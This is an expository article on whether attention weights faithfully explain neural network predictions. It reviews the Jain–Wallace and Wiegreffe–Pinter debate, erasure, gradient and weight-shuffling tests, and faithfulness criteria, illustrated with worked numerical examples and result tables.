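# Attention weights as explanations, and whether fixed attention is more transparent than learned attention

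## What attention weights are and what counts as a faithful explanation

Attention is an operation in neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking their weighted sum. The vectors usually represent words in a text, regions of an image or entries in a record. The multipliers, called attention weights, are non-negative and add up to 1, so each weight is one input position's share of the sum. Attention entered deep learning through machine translation in 2014 and then spread to computer vision, reinforcement learning and robotics (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021, *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*). It is the main operation of the transformer, the design used in today's large language models.

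Each attention weight belongs to one input position, so it is easy to display the weights for an input as a heatmap, called an attention map, and read the bright spots as the reasons for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading and largely rejected it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to much of their argument, and the dispute has continued since. A related claim is that a network with weights set in advance, which anyone can inspect, is more transparent than one that learns its weights. Judging either claim requires knowing what the weights multiply and what an explanation would have to get right.

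### A text classifier with one attention layer

Jain and Wallace describe the usual late-2010s design for a network that classifies text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The network first looks up each word's vector in a trained table. An encoder then turns these $T$ word vectors into $T$ hidden states, $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each position. In most of their models the encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once forwards and once backwards, so $h_t$ carries some information about the neighbouring words as well as word $t$. For comparison, they also built an encoder that passes each word vector through a small layer separately.

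Next, a scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector $Q$ and returns a single number, $e_t$. If the task is to answer a question about a passage, $Q$ encodes the question. A review classifier has no second text, and there trained parameters do the work of the query. Two scoring functions are common. Additive attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced, is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

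$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained parameters. Scaled dot-product attention, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, multiplies the two vectors directly and divides by the square root of $m$, the number of components in each:

$$e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot Q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Without the division, the scores in large models would lie far apart, because the dot product has variance $m$ if the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The next step would then put almost all the weight on one position, and the resulting tiny gradients would slow training.

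That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(e_s)}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1, so one weight can rise only if another falls. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

Finally the network forms the weighted sum $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ and hands it to the output layer, which computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$. The vector $\theta$ is trained, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because a weighted sum is linear, one can move $\theta$ inside it:

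$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The review's sentiment score before $\sigma$ is a sum with one term per word. Each term is the weight $\alpha_t$ times $\theta \cdot h_t$, which is what the score would be if the hidden state $h_t$ had all the weight.

A clipped three-word review, "the film awful", makes this concrete. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is that of the formulas above.

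| Word | Score $e_t$ | $\exp(e_t)$ | Weight $\alpha_t$ | Push $\theta \cdot h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.00 | 7.39 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| film | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| awful | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.20 | −3.00 |

The sentiment score is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.20 × (−3.00) = −0.545. The classifier labels the review negative because the score is below zero.

### Queries, keys, values and heads

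In the classifier each hidden state does two jobs: it enters the scoring function, and it is also the vector that the weight multiplies. Vaswani and colleagues separated the two jobs in the transformer. Each position $i$ holds a vector, and three trained matrices turn it into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weight multiplies the value at position $j$. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the number of components in a key, the whole operation is

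$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Every position now has its own set of weights over the positions it attends to, so an attention map is a square matrix rather than the single row the classifier had. In models that generate text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

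A transformer layer also runs several such computations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own trained matrices. It joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more trained matrix:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1, \dots, \mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O$$

where

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{Attention}(QW_i^Q,\, KW_i^K,\, VW_i^V)$$

The layer then adds the result to the vector that the position held before. The original translation model had eight heads per attention block, with one block in each of its six encoder layers and two in each of its six decoder layers. It therefore produces 144 attention maps for one sentence pair, and anyone who wants a single map must choose among them or average them.

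### Why people came to read weights as reasons

The practice of reading attention weights as explanations began with machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the source sentence as a single vector of fixed size, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues let the decoder, the part that writes the translation, compute a new set of weights over the source words for each word it produced. They plotted these weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French along the other. Where the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the grid linked "zone" to "Area", "économique" to "Economic" and "européenne" to "European". A reader who knew both languages could quickly check these links. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such plots show which source positions "were considered more important when generating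 the target word".

Translation is a favourable case for this reading because there is an independent standard for which words correspond to which. The standard for image captioning is rougher. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) divided each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and had the network weight all 196 regions anew for each word of the caption. They enlarged the weights sixteenfold, blurred them and laid them over the picture. They thought the maps added "an extra layer of interpretability" and gave an intuition of why the model made mistakes, such as captioning a picture "A woman holding a clock in her hand". The overlays look more exact than they are because, as Xu and colleagues point out, neighbouring regions draw on heavily overlapping parts of the photograph.

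Medicine supplied the practical motive, since clinicians want grounds for a prediction before they act on it. In *RETAIN*, one of the first medical claims for attention, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure from the health records of about 264,000 patients, with one attention weight for each past visit. They deliberately kept the visit vectors simple and used recurrent networks only to produce the weights. They warned that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential "but not why". To find out which diagnosis or drug mattered, they went beyond a plain heatmap of the weights. They held the weights constant and multiplied each one by the other terms on the path from that entry to the output.

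Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018). Hospitals label each stay with billing and diagnosis codes, and the model chose among almost 9,000 of them after reading the discharge summary. It computed separate attention weights for each code, and the snippet of text with the largest weight served as the explanation for that code. Wiegreffe later co-wrote the 2019 reply to Jain and Wallace.

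By then the general view was firm enough for Jain and Wallace to sum it up with a sentence from Li and colleagues (2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Vaswani and colleagues had mentioned interpretability only as a possible side benefit of the transformer. The view has survived the dispute, and *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, still lists some interpretability among the advantages of attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words that their instructions forbid, disagrees and calls attention weights "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use". In the study's hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use the word and 0.012 when it did not.

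### Faithful and plausible explanations

To test whether attention explains a model's predictions, Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to evaluate text snippets chosen by four methods. For 100 predicted codes, he saw the snippets without the methods' names and marked those that adequately explained why the code was there. He rated 46 of the attention snippets informative and 22 highly informative, compared with 41 and 18 for a logistic regression and 36 and 13 for a convolutional network without attention. The fourth method, which scored 48 and 20, picked the words in the summary that most resembled the official description of the code and never consulted the prediction model. The comparison helped this method somewhat by leaving out the roughly 12% of cases in which no words matched. Such a method cannot reveal what the model did, yet the physician rated it about as highly as attention,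 so his ratings did not measure the link between snippet and prediction.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's main example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

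Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of models advertised as interpretable by design, because that claim still has to be verified. Their example is attention, which researchers took to be inherently interpretable before anyone had checked.

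Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests lean on one or more of the following assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that gives different explanations for two such models is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations differ between such cases is then unfaithful.
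- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Only then can a heatmap be faithful, and one can check it by erasure, which means removing a part and measuring how the output changes.

None of these assumptions is reliable. Two programs can sort every list identically by quite different methods, which counts against the first assumption, and the word "not" hardly contributes independently of the word after it, which counts against the last. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumptions, but they point out that the two sides in 2019 relied on different ones. Jain and Wallace relied on the similarity of decisions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the comparison of whole models.

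They also doubt that it is worth trying to classify explanations as simply "faithful" or "unfaithful". Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. This seems right, because a single counterexample shows that attention maps can mislead but is weak evidence of how often they do. Faithfulness also can't be the only criterion. If it were, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) observe in their overview of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, the best explanation would be the model itself, with its millions of parameters.

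### Seeing how a part works and saying why an output came out

Much of the argument about transparency confuses whether a person can see how a component works with whether they can say why a particular input produced a particular output. A school that averages five exam marks with equal weight has an entirely open rule, but a pupil who wants to know why she failed still has to look at her marks. Conversely, an analyst who erases words one at a time may discover which of them a prediction depends on without learning anything about how the model computes it.

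*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it, though it acknowledges that the distinction is not absolute. It also describes levels of transparency: a person may be able to grasp a whole model at once (simulatability), make sense of its individual parts (decomposability), or understand the algorithm that trained it. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) applies these terms to a close variant of the medical coding model. That variant is neither simulatable nor decomposable, because it has more than six million learned parameters, none of which has an intuitive meaning by itself. Its attention weights do give some insight, because they show which regions of the text received more weight in the final classification.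 Whether they also explain to a clinician why the model assigned a particular code to a particular patient depends on how they relate to the rest of the model.

Where the weights come from also matters, and the literature uses the terms for this loosely. Learned attention computes its weights from the input using trained parameters, as all the models described so far do. Fixed attention uses weights that are set before training and don't depend on the content of the input, such as an equal weight for every word. Rule-based attention uses weights that change with the input but follow a written rule, such as "share the weight equally among the adjectives". A frozen attention pattern is the set of weights that a trained model produced on one input, which an analyst holds constant while studying the rest of the model.

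Attention weights taken from a trained model are easy to confuse with fixed attention, because Wiegreffe and Pinter call both "frozen". In one experiment they forced a classifier to weight all its hidden states equally, which is fixed attention. In another they took the weights that a trained LSTM had produced for each text and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. Those weights also stayed constant, and anyone could print them out, but the LSTM had computed them for each text from its trained parameters, rather than a person choosing them.

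## How well attention weights rank the inputs that matter

If attention weights explain an output, words with large weights should affect it more than words with small ones. Two groups tested this in 2019 on the text classifiers of the time. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of each word's importance. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith removed weights from trained models and recorded whether the prediction changed. Both groups found that the weights were a weak guide to importance when a recurrent encoder had processed the text first, and a much better one when the encoder kept the words separate.

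### Correlation with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball, business and world news, and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions about CNN articles and short synthetic stories (the bAbI tasks), and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Average text length ranged from 8 words in the easiest bAbI task to almost 2,200 in the discharge summaries of anaemia patients.

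Their first measure of importance, leave-one-out, is a form of erasure. They deleted one word, ran the whole network again and took the total variation distance between the old and new outputs. With two classes, that distance is simply the change in the probability of either class. The second measure is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the word's own input changes slightly:

$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

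Here $x_t$ is the input entry that marks which word stands at position $t$.

A small change to a word affects the output by altering both the hidden states and the attention weights that the network computes from them. Jain and Wallace treated the weights as constants when computing gradients, because they wanted to measure how much a word matters given the attention shown in the heatmap. Leave-one-out doesn't require this choice, because the network recomputes everything after a word is deleted, and it gave similar results.

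To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. One takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are reversed, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In the invented review from the previous section, "the film awful", the weights rank the words "the", "awful", "film". If another measure ranked them "awful", "film", "the", the two rankings would agree on one pair and disagree on the other two, so tau would be (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

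The table gives the mean tau between attention weights and each measure for some of the tasks. A range spans the means for the separate classes.

| Task | Average words | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
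| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Inference between sentences | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all the tasks, the mean correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple encoder, which does not combine information from different words. The two rankings agree on 54% of pairs when tau is 0.08, which is hardly better than chance, on 70% when it is 0.40, and on 92% when it is 0.84.

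For single sentences, the correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the weights tracked the gradients well in some sentences and not at all in others. In one negative film review, the attention map highlighted the word "waste", which looks like an excellent reason for the verdict, yet tau was only 0.29. In the hospital summaries, the correlation was statistically significant for every document, but mainly because the documents were long enough to make even a modest correlation easy to detect.

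It is no surprise that the simple encoder does better. With the weights held constant, and each hidden state depending on one word only, the gradient for word $t$ is proportional to

$$\alpha_t \left|\frac{\partial(\theta \cdot h_t)}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

The attention weight is a factor in the measure. In a recurrent encoder, one word can influence many hidden states, so its gradient depends on many weights besides its own. The simple encoder classified texts about as well as the recurrent one but was markedly worse at answering questions, so the high 0.84 in the table comes from a model that performed poorly on its task.

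### The objection about noise

Tau counts every pair of words equally. A long review contains many words that barely affect the prediction, and any method will rank them in a more or less arbitrary order. Pairs of these words could pull tau towards zero even if the weights identified the important words perfectly.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but gave two reasons to think noise was not the main cause. If it were, it should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, but with the recurrent encoder that correlation was generally higher than attention's correlation with either measure, by 0.2 or more on average. The exception was SNLI, where attention correlated with leave-one-out more strongly than gradients did. Noise should also affect the simple encoder as much as the recurrent one, but the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375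 higher for the simple encoder.

The reply is good, but it leaves open the possibility that the weights rank the top few words correctly and the rest unreliably, which would be enough for most people who look at heatmaps. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this and noted that it would be hard to say how many words should count as the top few. They also found signs of it, since attention agreed better with the other measures on the drug tweets and the diabetes summaries, where a handful of words nearly determine the positive class.

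### Removing a weight to see whether the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used an easier test, asking whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the weighted sum. They called this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. A heatmap can mislead because the encoder has already blended the words in those hidden states, or because the weights misrepresent what the attention layer does with them. Their test covered only the second problem.

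Serrano and Smith's models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the models were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentence vectors and another that combined sentence vectors into a document vector. The others were flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. In both kinds, Serrano and Smith manipulated only the last attention layer. They set one weight to zero, divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they again added up to 1, and reran the output layer. Without the division, the document vector would have shrunk towards zero, and the output layer had not been trained on such vectors.

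The three-word review shows how this works. Its original score is −0.545, which makes it negative. Erasing "the" leaves weights of 0.10 for "film" and 0.20 for "awful", which become 1/3 and 2/3. The new score is 1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × (−3.00) = −1.93. Doing the same for the other two words gives this:

| Word erased | Its weight | New score | Probability of "positive" (originally 0.37) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
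| the | 0.70 | −1.93 | 0.13 | negative |
| film | 0.10 | −0.63 | 0.35 | negative |
| awful | 0.20 | +0.07 | 0.52 | positive |

Only the removal of "awful" flips the decision, though "the" has more than three times its weight. In a model without mixing, erasing word $t$ changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\left(S - \theta \cdot h_t\right)$$

where $S$ is the original score. The effect grows with the weight, but it also depends on how far the word's own push lies from the overall score, and the heatmap doesn't show that.

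In the trained models, Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the highest attention weight with that of removing another weight chosen at random. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output distribution more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost tied. This counts in favour of attention, but the effects were often tiny. Even when the highest weight exceeded the other by 0.4, the two removals often changed the output by almost the same amount.

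Decision flips gave similar results. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing the top-weighted sentence flipped the decision for roughly 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. In 84 to 90% of cases, neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these models usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

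The top sentence may still have mattered in some of those cases, because a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to signal its topic. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. If either of two inputs is sufficient for a decision, removing just one changes nothing, so a test that removes inputs one at a time will wrongly count the first one removed as useless.

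### Removing many weights in order

To deal with shared evidence, Serrano and Smith removed weights one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the items that hold up the decision near the top, so that a few removals suffice. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision. Finding that set means trying every subset, though, and their number doubles with each additional item. They therefore compared four rankings:

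- a random order
- the attention weights, largest first
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, largest first
- the gradient multiplied by the weight

Unlike Jain and Wallace's gradients, the ones here measure the effect of changing a weight rather than a word. In the three-word review, increasing the weight on "awful" makes the negative verdict more certain, while increasing either of the other weights makes it less certain. The gradient ranking therefore puts "awful" first, and removing it flips the decision. The attention ranking puts "the" first, and removing it leaves the decision unchanged, so flipping it takes a second removal.

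In the trained models, attention usually beat the random order but fell well short of the gradient rankings. Serrano and Smith trained 16 models with encoders, and in ten of them the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-flipping set than attention did for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Its advantage came mostly from documents that needed several removals. When only the first item was removed, the gradient's choice flipped the decision less often than attention's did in 14 of all 24 models. The product of gradient and attention weight did better than attention even on the first item in all 24, which suggests that the weights carry some useful information that is incomplete without the gradient.

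This part of Serrano and Smith's study is harder to dismiss than a low correlation, because it doesn't depend on gradients being the correct ranking. If any method finds a smaller set of hidden states that flips the decision than attention does, the attention ranking didn't find the smallest one. The test doesn't establish how far attention fell short, because none of the four rankings is sure to find the smallest set.

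Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated the comparison by deleting words from the input instead of zeroing their weights. They averaged over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT, an early transformer. With additive attention, deleting the word with the largest weight flipped 8.4% of decisions, compared with 8.2% for the gradient's top-ranked word and 11.7% for the product's. With scaled dot-product attention, the figures were 5.4%, 6.9% and 8.2%. So the product still does best when words are deleted, while the gap between attention and the plain gradient is small and depends on the type of attention.

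### The difference the encoder makes

Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could travel between words before it reached the attention layer. Some models had a recurrent encoder, which could carry information across the whole text. Others had a convolutional encoder, which let each word mix only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. A third set had no encoder, so the attention layer received the word vectors directly.

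With the recurrent encoder, the flat models usually computed attention over about a hundred words, and sometimes several hundred, with most of the weight on a few of them. Yet changing the decision often required removing a large fraction of the words, and in some cases half of the documents kept their label until nearly all the weights were gone. An explanation that needs so many words is of little use to a reader, even if the ranking is right. Decisions changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder, and after fewer still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better, although the product of the two often ranked them better than either.

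Random removal also flipped decisions faster in the models without an encoder, so some of the improvement arose because their decisions were more fragile to begin with. These models were less accurate too, with the flat ones scoring 3 to 6 percentage points below flat models with a recurrent encoder.

The effect of the encoder is the best-supported result of the two studies. Jain and Wallace found it with correlations and Serrano and Smith with decision flips, on mostly different datasets. It also doesn't depend on how high a correlation should be, because the measure stays the same and only the encoder changes. The effect probably arises because a recurrent encoder spreads evidence from a few words across many hidden states.

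These findings may not extend beyond such models. Serrano and Smith tested classifiers with one attention head and manipulated only the last attention layer. They warned that decision flips would be too crude a measure in translation or language modelling, where almost any change could alter the next word. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early dispute rested largely on encoder models doing classification.

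### What disagreement between importance measures can prove

Jain and Wallace said that consistently poor agreement between attention and several measures of word importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out, should worry people who rely on attention. They did not claim that these measures give a word's true importance, and they conceded that the level of agreement to demand is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected their other main experiment, which searched for alternative weights that leave the prediction unchanged. They accepted this comparison, as Bibal and colleagues note, but later work has been more critical of it.

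Two tests of attention disagree on the three-word review. The first ranks words by leave-one-out, as Jain and Wallace did. The probability changes by 0.24 without "the", by 0.15 without "awful" and by 0.02 without "film". The attention weights are in the same order, so tau is 1. But by the decision-flip test, applied to the same deletions, attention put the wrong word first. The tests differ because total variation distance ignores direction. Removing "the" has the largest effect, but it makes the model more confident that the review is negative, and someone who asks why the model called the review negative presumably wants the words that pushed it that way.

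Attention weights can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction, since they are never negative. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives an example from a small sentiment classifier with several attention heads. Averaging the weights over the heads and taking the largest both rank "popular" first. The gradient-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, all rank a different word first. Every method rates "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input mark it as counting against the film.

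Tests designed to measure faithfulness conflict in the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three of them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. Infidelity is the error in using the importance scores to predict the effects of many small changes. They proved that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, so the choice of test partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

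Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, directly tested the idea of judging attention by its agreement with other methods. They used five newer importance methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They applied these methods to Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into one score per word.

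| Mean Kendall's tau | Recurrent classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

For the recurrent classifier, this supports Jain and Wallace, since the other methods agree with one another far better than attention agrees with them. The argument fails for the transformer, because the methods used to judge attention agree with one another even less than they agree with attention. Anyone who rejects attention for its low correlations would have to reject nearly all of those methods too. Jain and Wallace's answer to the noise objection relied on the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, so it can't be assumed to hold for transformers either.

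Heatmaps may look similar even when tau is low. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), their longer account of the work, Neely and colleagues show a sentence for which almost all the methods highlight "technically" and roughly the same other words. The average tau between the methods is still only 0.01, because they rank the remaining words differently. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together produce a contradiction, it is unclear which should come first. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the results fit human intuition. This advice is weaker than their criticism, because fitting human intuition does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

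Disagreement between two methods is more informative when they are supposed to compute the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every importance method makes assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent and which blank input to compare with. Two methods with different assumptions can disagree without either being wrong. But Neely and colleagues also compared two approximations of SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words. On DistilBERT, the tau between the two was between 0.04 and 0.18. If both approximations start from the same assumptions, at least one must be a poor estimate.

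Like disagreement, agreement between importance methods doesn't show whether any of them is right, because methods that share assumptions can make the same mistakes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a network's internal activity. In one part of the study, three importance methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the measured effects of intervening on the features.

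Interventions are a better standard, but they favour methods that resemble them. *Reading Why* (2026) uses deletion to compare several ways of ranking words. Leave-one-out comes within 0.3 points of the ceiling, which is the share of test pairs in which deleting some single word changes the answer. But leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of deleting them, so its high score is weak evidence of its merits as an explanation. Attention weights score well below it, which matters if one cares about the effects of deletion.

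One way to test attention weights is to build a task in which the inputs that matter are known in advance. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the text predicted the label. Then they changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". A recurrent classifier with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3%, still barely above the 7.9% that equal weights would give.

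In a variation, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative, and those in the second half were decoys. The first model they trained put its attention on exactly the informative articles. When they trained it ten more times, accuracy was as high as before, but the attention pattern did not persist.

These results show that an attention map can miss the only words that matter, and they don't depend on comparison with another importance method. They are weaker evidence that the weights themselves are wrong. A recurrent encoder could have copied the information from each article into the hidden states of nearby words, and large weights on those states would then be appropriate. The mistake would be printing the weights over the words, as heatmaps do.

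## Whether different attention weights can give the same prediction

Besides comparing rankings, Jain and Wallace asked whether a prediction depends on the particular attention weights. Suppose the attention map for a negative film review highlights "waste", but the network would have reached the same verdict with its weight on "was". They argued that nobody could then conclude that the network reached its verdict because it attended to "waste". They looked for such cases by shuffling the weights and by searching for replacements that were as different as possible from the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such replacements exist but denied that they discredit attention as an explanation.

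### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace computed the trained network's hidden states and attention weights, then randomly shuffled the weights among the words. They kept the hidden states fixed, reran the output layer and measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the old and new predictions. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median TVD.

In the three-word review "the film awful", the attention weights are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and the probability of "positive" is 0.37. Swapping the weights of "the" and "film" raises that probability by only 0.02, because their hidden states have almost the same effect on the score. Moving the 0.70 weight to "awful" lowers it by about 0.25. So if shuffling the weights hardly changes a prediction, the hidden states that gained weight must have about the same effect on the output as those that lost it.

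With a recurrent encoder, shuffling the attention weights produced only a small median change in the output for many texts, even though one word had a large weight. For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. The main exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling changed the output considerably when the model had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace again pointed to the few words that nearly determine the diagnosis, since the probability of diabetes drops once those words lose their weight.

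Almost half of the shuffles could overturn a prediction without affecting the median. The effect of changing the weights also depends on the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had much more effect on questions about CNN articles, where the model has many possible answers. Bibal and colleagues describe a broader comparison by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who likened attention to a simple gate in models that classify a single text. But in translation and in inference between two sentences, altering the learned weights significantly reduced performance.

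### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle may miss alternatives that a deliberate search would find. Jain and Wallace therefore looked for weights as far as possible from the original ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the distance between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\sum_t \alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\tfrac12\sum_t \beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

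It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its ceiling, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. For each text they searched for $k$ alternatives $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ to the original weights $\hat\alpha$ by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big)$$

subject to

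$$\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The first sum increases as the alternatives move further from the original weights, and the second increases as they differ more from each other. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification, so the probability of a class could change by at most one percentage point. It was 0.05 for question answering, because small changes across many possible answers add up. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and used a standard gradient-based optimiser. They then recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

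For the three-word review, weights of 0, 0.767 and 0.233 also give a score of −0.545, although the word with the most weight in the original map now has none. The JSD between the two maps is about 0.39.

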